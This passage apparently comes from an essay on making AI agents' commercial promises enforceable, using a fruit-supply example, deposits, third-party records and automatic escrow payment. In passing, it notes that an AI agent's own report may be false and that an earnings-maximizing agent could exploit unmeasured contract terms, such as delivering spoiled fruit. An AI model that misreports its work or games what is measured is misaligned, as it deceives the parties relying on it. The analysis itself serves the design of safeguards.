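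The parties can also make violations easier to detect by writing more specific commitments. "We'll deliver 100 crates of at least 10 kilograms each to your warehouse by noon on Friday" is easier to check than "We'll send good fruit soon" because it specifies an amount, a place and a deadline. The parties can settle most disputes by weighing the crates and checking when they arrived. The contracts in Kramár and colleagues' Diplomacy experiment were easy to police for the same reason. When an agent makes a promise, a monitor can also check that it has the means to keep it.

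Precise terms are useful only if there is a record of what happened. An AI agent's own report may be false, so the record should come from the payment system or the warehouse. The parties should also agree in advance on which record counts, or each may later choose the one that favors it.

A deposit then guarantees payment of the penalty. Suppose a breach gains the supplier 2, and the records reveal 95% of breaches and wrongly show one in 1% of kept promises. A deposit of 2 / 0.94, or about 2.13, satisfies the deterrence condition, and an honest supplier expects to lose only about 0.02. A deposit also deters breaches until the last day of a relationship. But even an honest supplier can't offer one without spare money. A buyer that holds the deposit and decides when to keep it has a reason to invent a breach, so a third party should hold it and decide when it is forfeited.

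Automatic performance goes further by removing the opportunity to break the promise. The buyer pays in advance into a software-controlled account, which releases the money when the warehouse records the delivery. The buyer then can't take the fruit and refuse to pay. This works for promises that software can carry out, such as transferring money or giving access to data, but not for physical work such as picking the fruit.

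Whether automatic payment discourages evasion depends partly on the record that triggers the payment. If the software checks only the number and weight of fruit crates, a supplier could fill them with spoiled fruit and still get paid. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that suppliers will neglect whatever a contract doesn't measure. An AI agent trained to maximize its earnings could find such gaps without planning to cheat.

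Some parts of a deal can't be automated. Quality and effort are often hard to measure. A promise to keep a secret has no moment of delivery, and no log can show that an agent never passed the information on through an unrecorded channel. Statements about what an agent knows, or the most it would pay, aren't promises to act, so they involve no action to automate.

The parties also cannot foresee every event. Software that checks only whether the deadline was met will take an honest supplier's deposit when a flood delays delivery. The contract can make an exception for officially recorded floods, but the next obstacle may be a strike. A general exception for events beyond the supplier's control would cover both, but someone would again have to check excuses.
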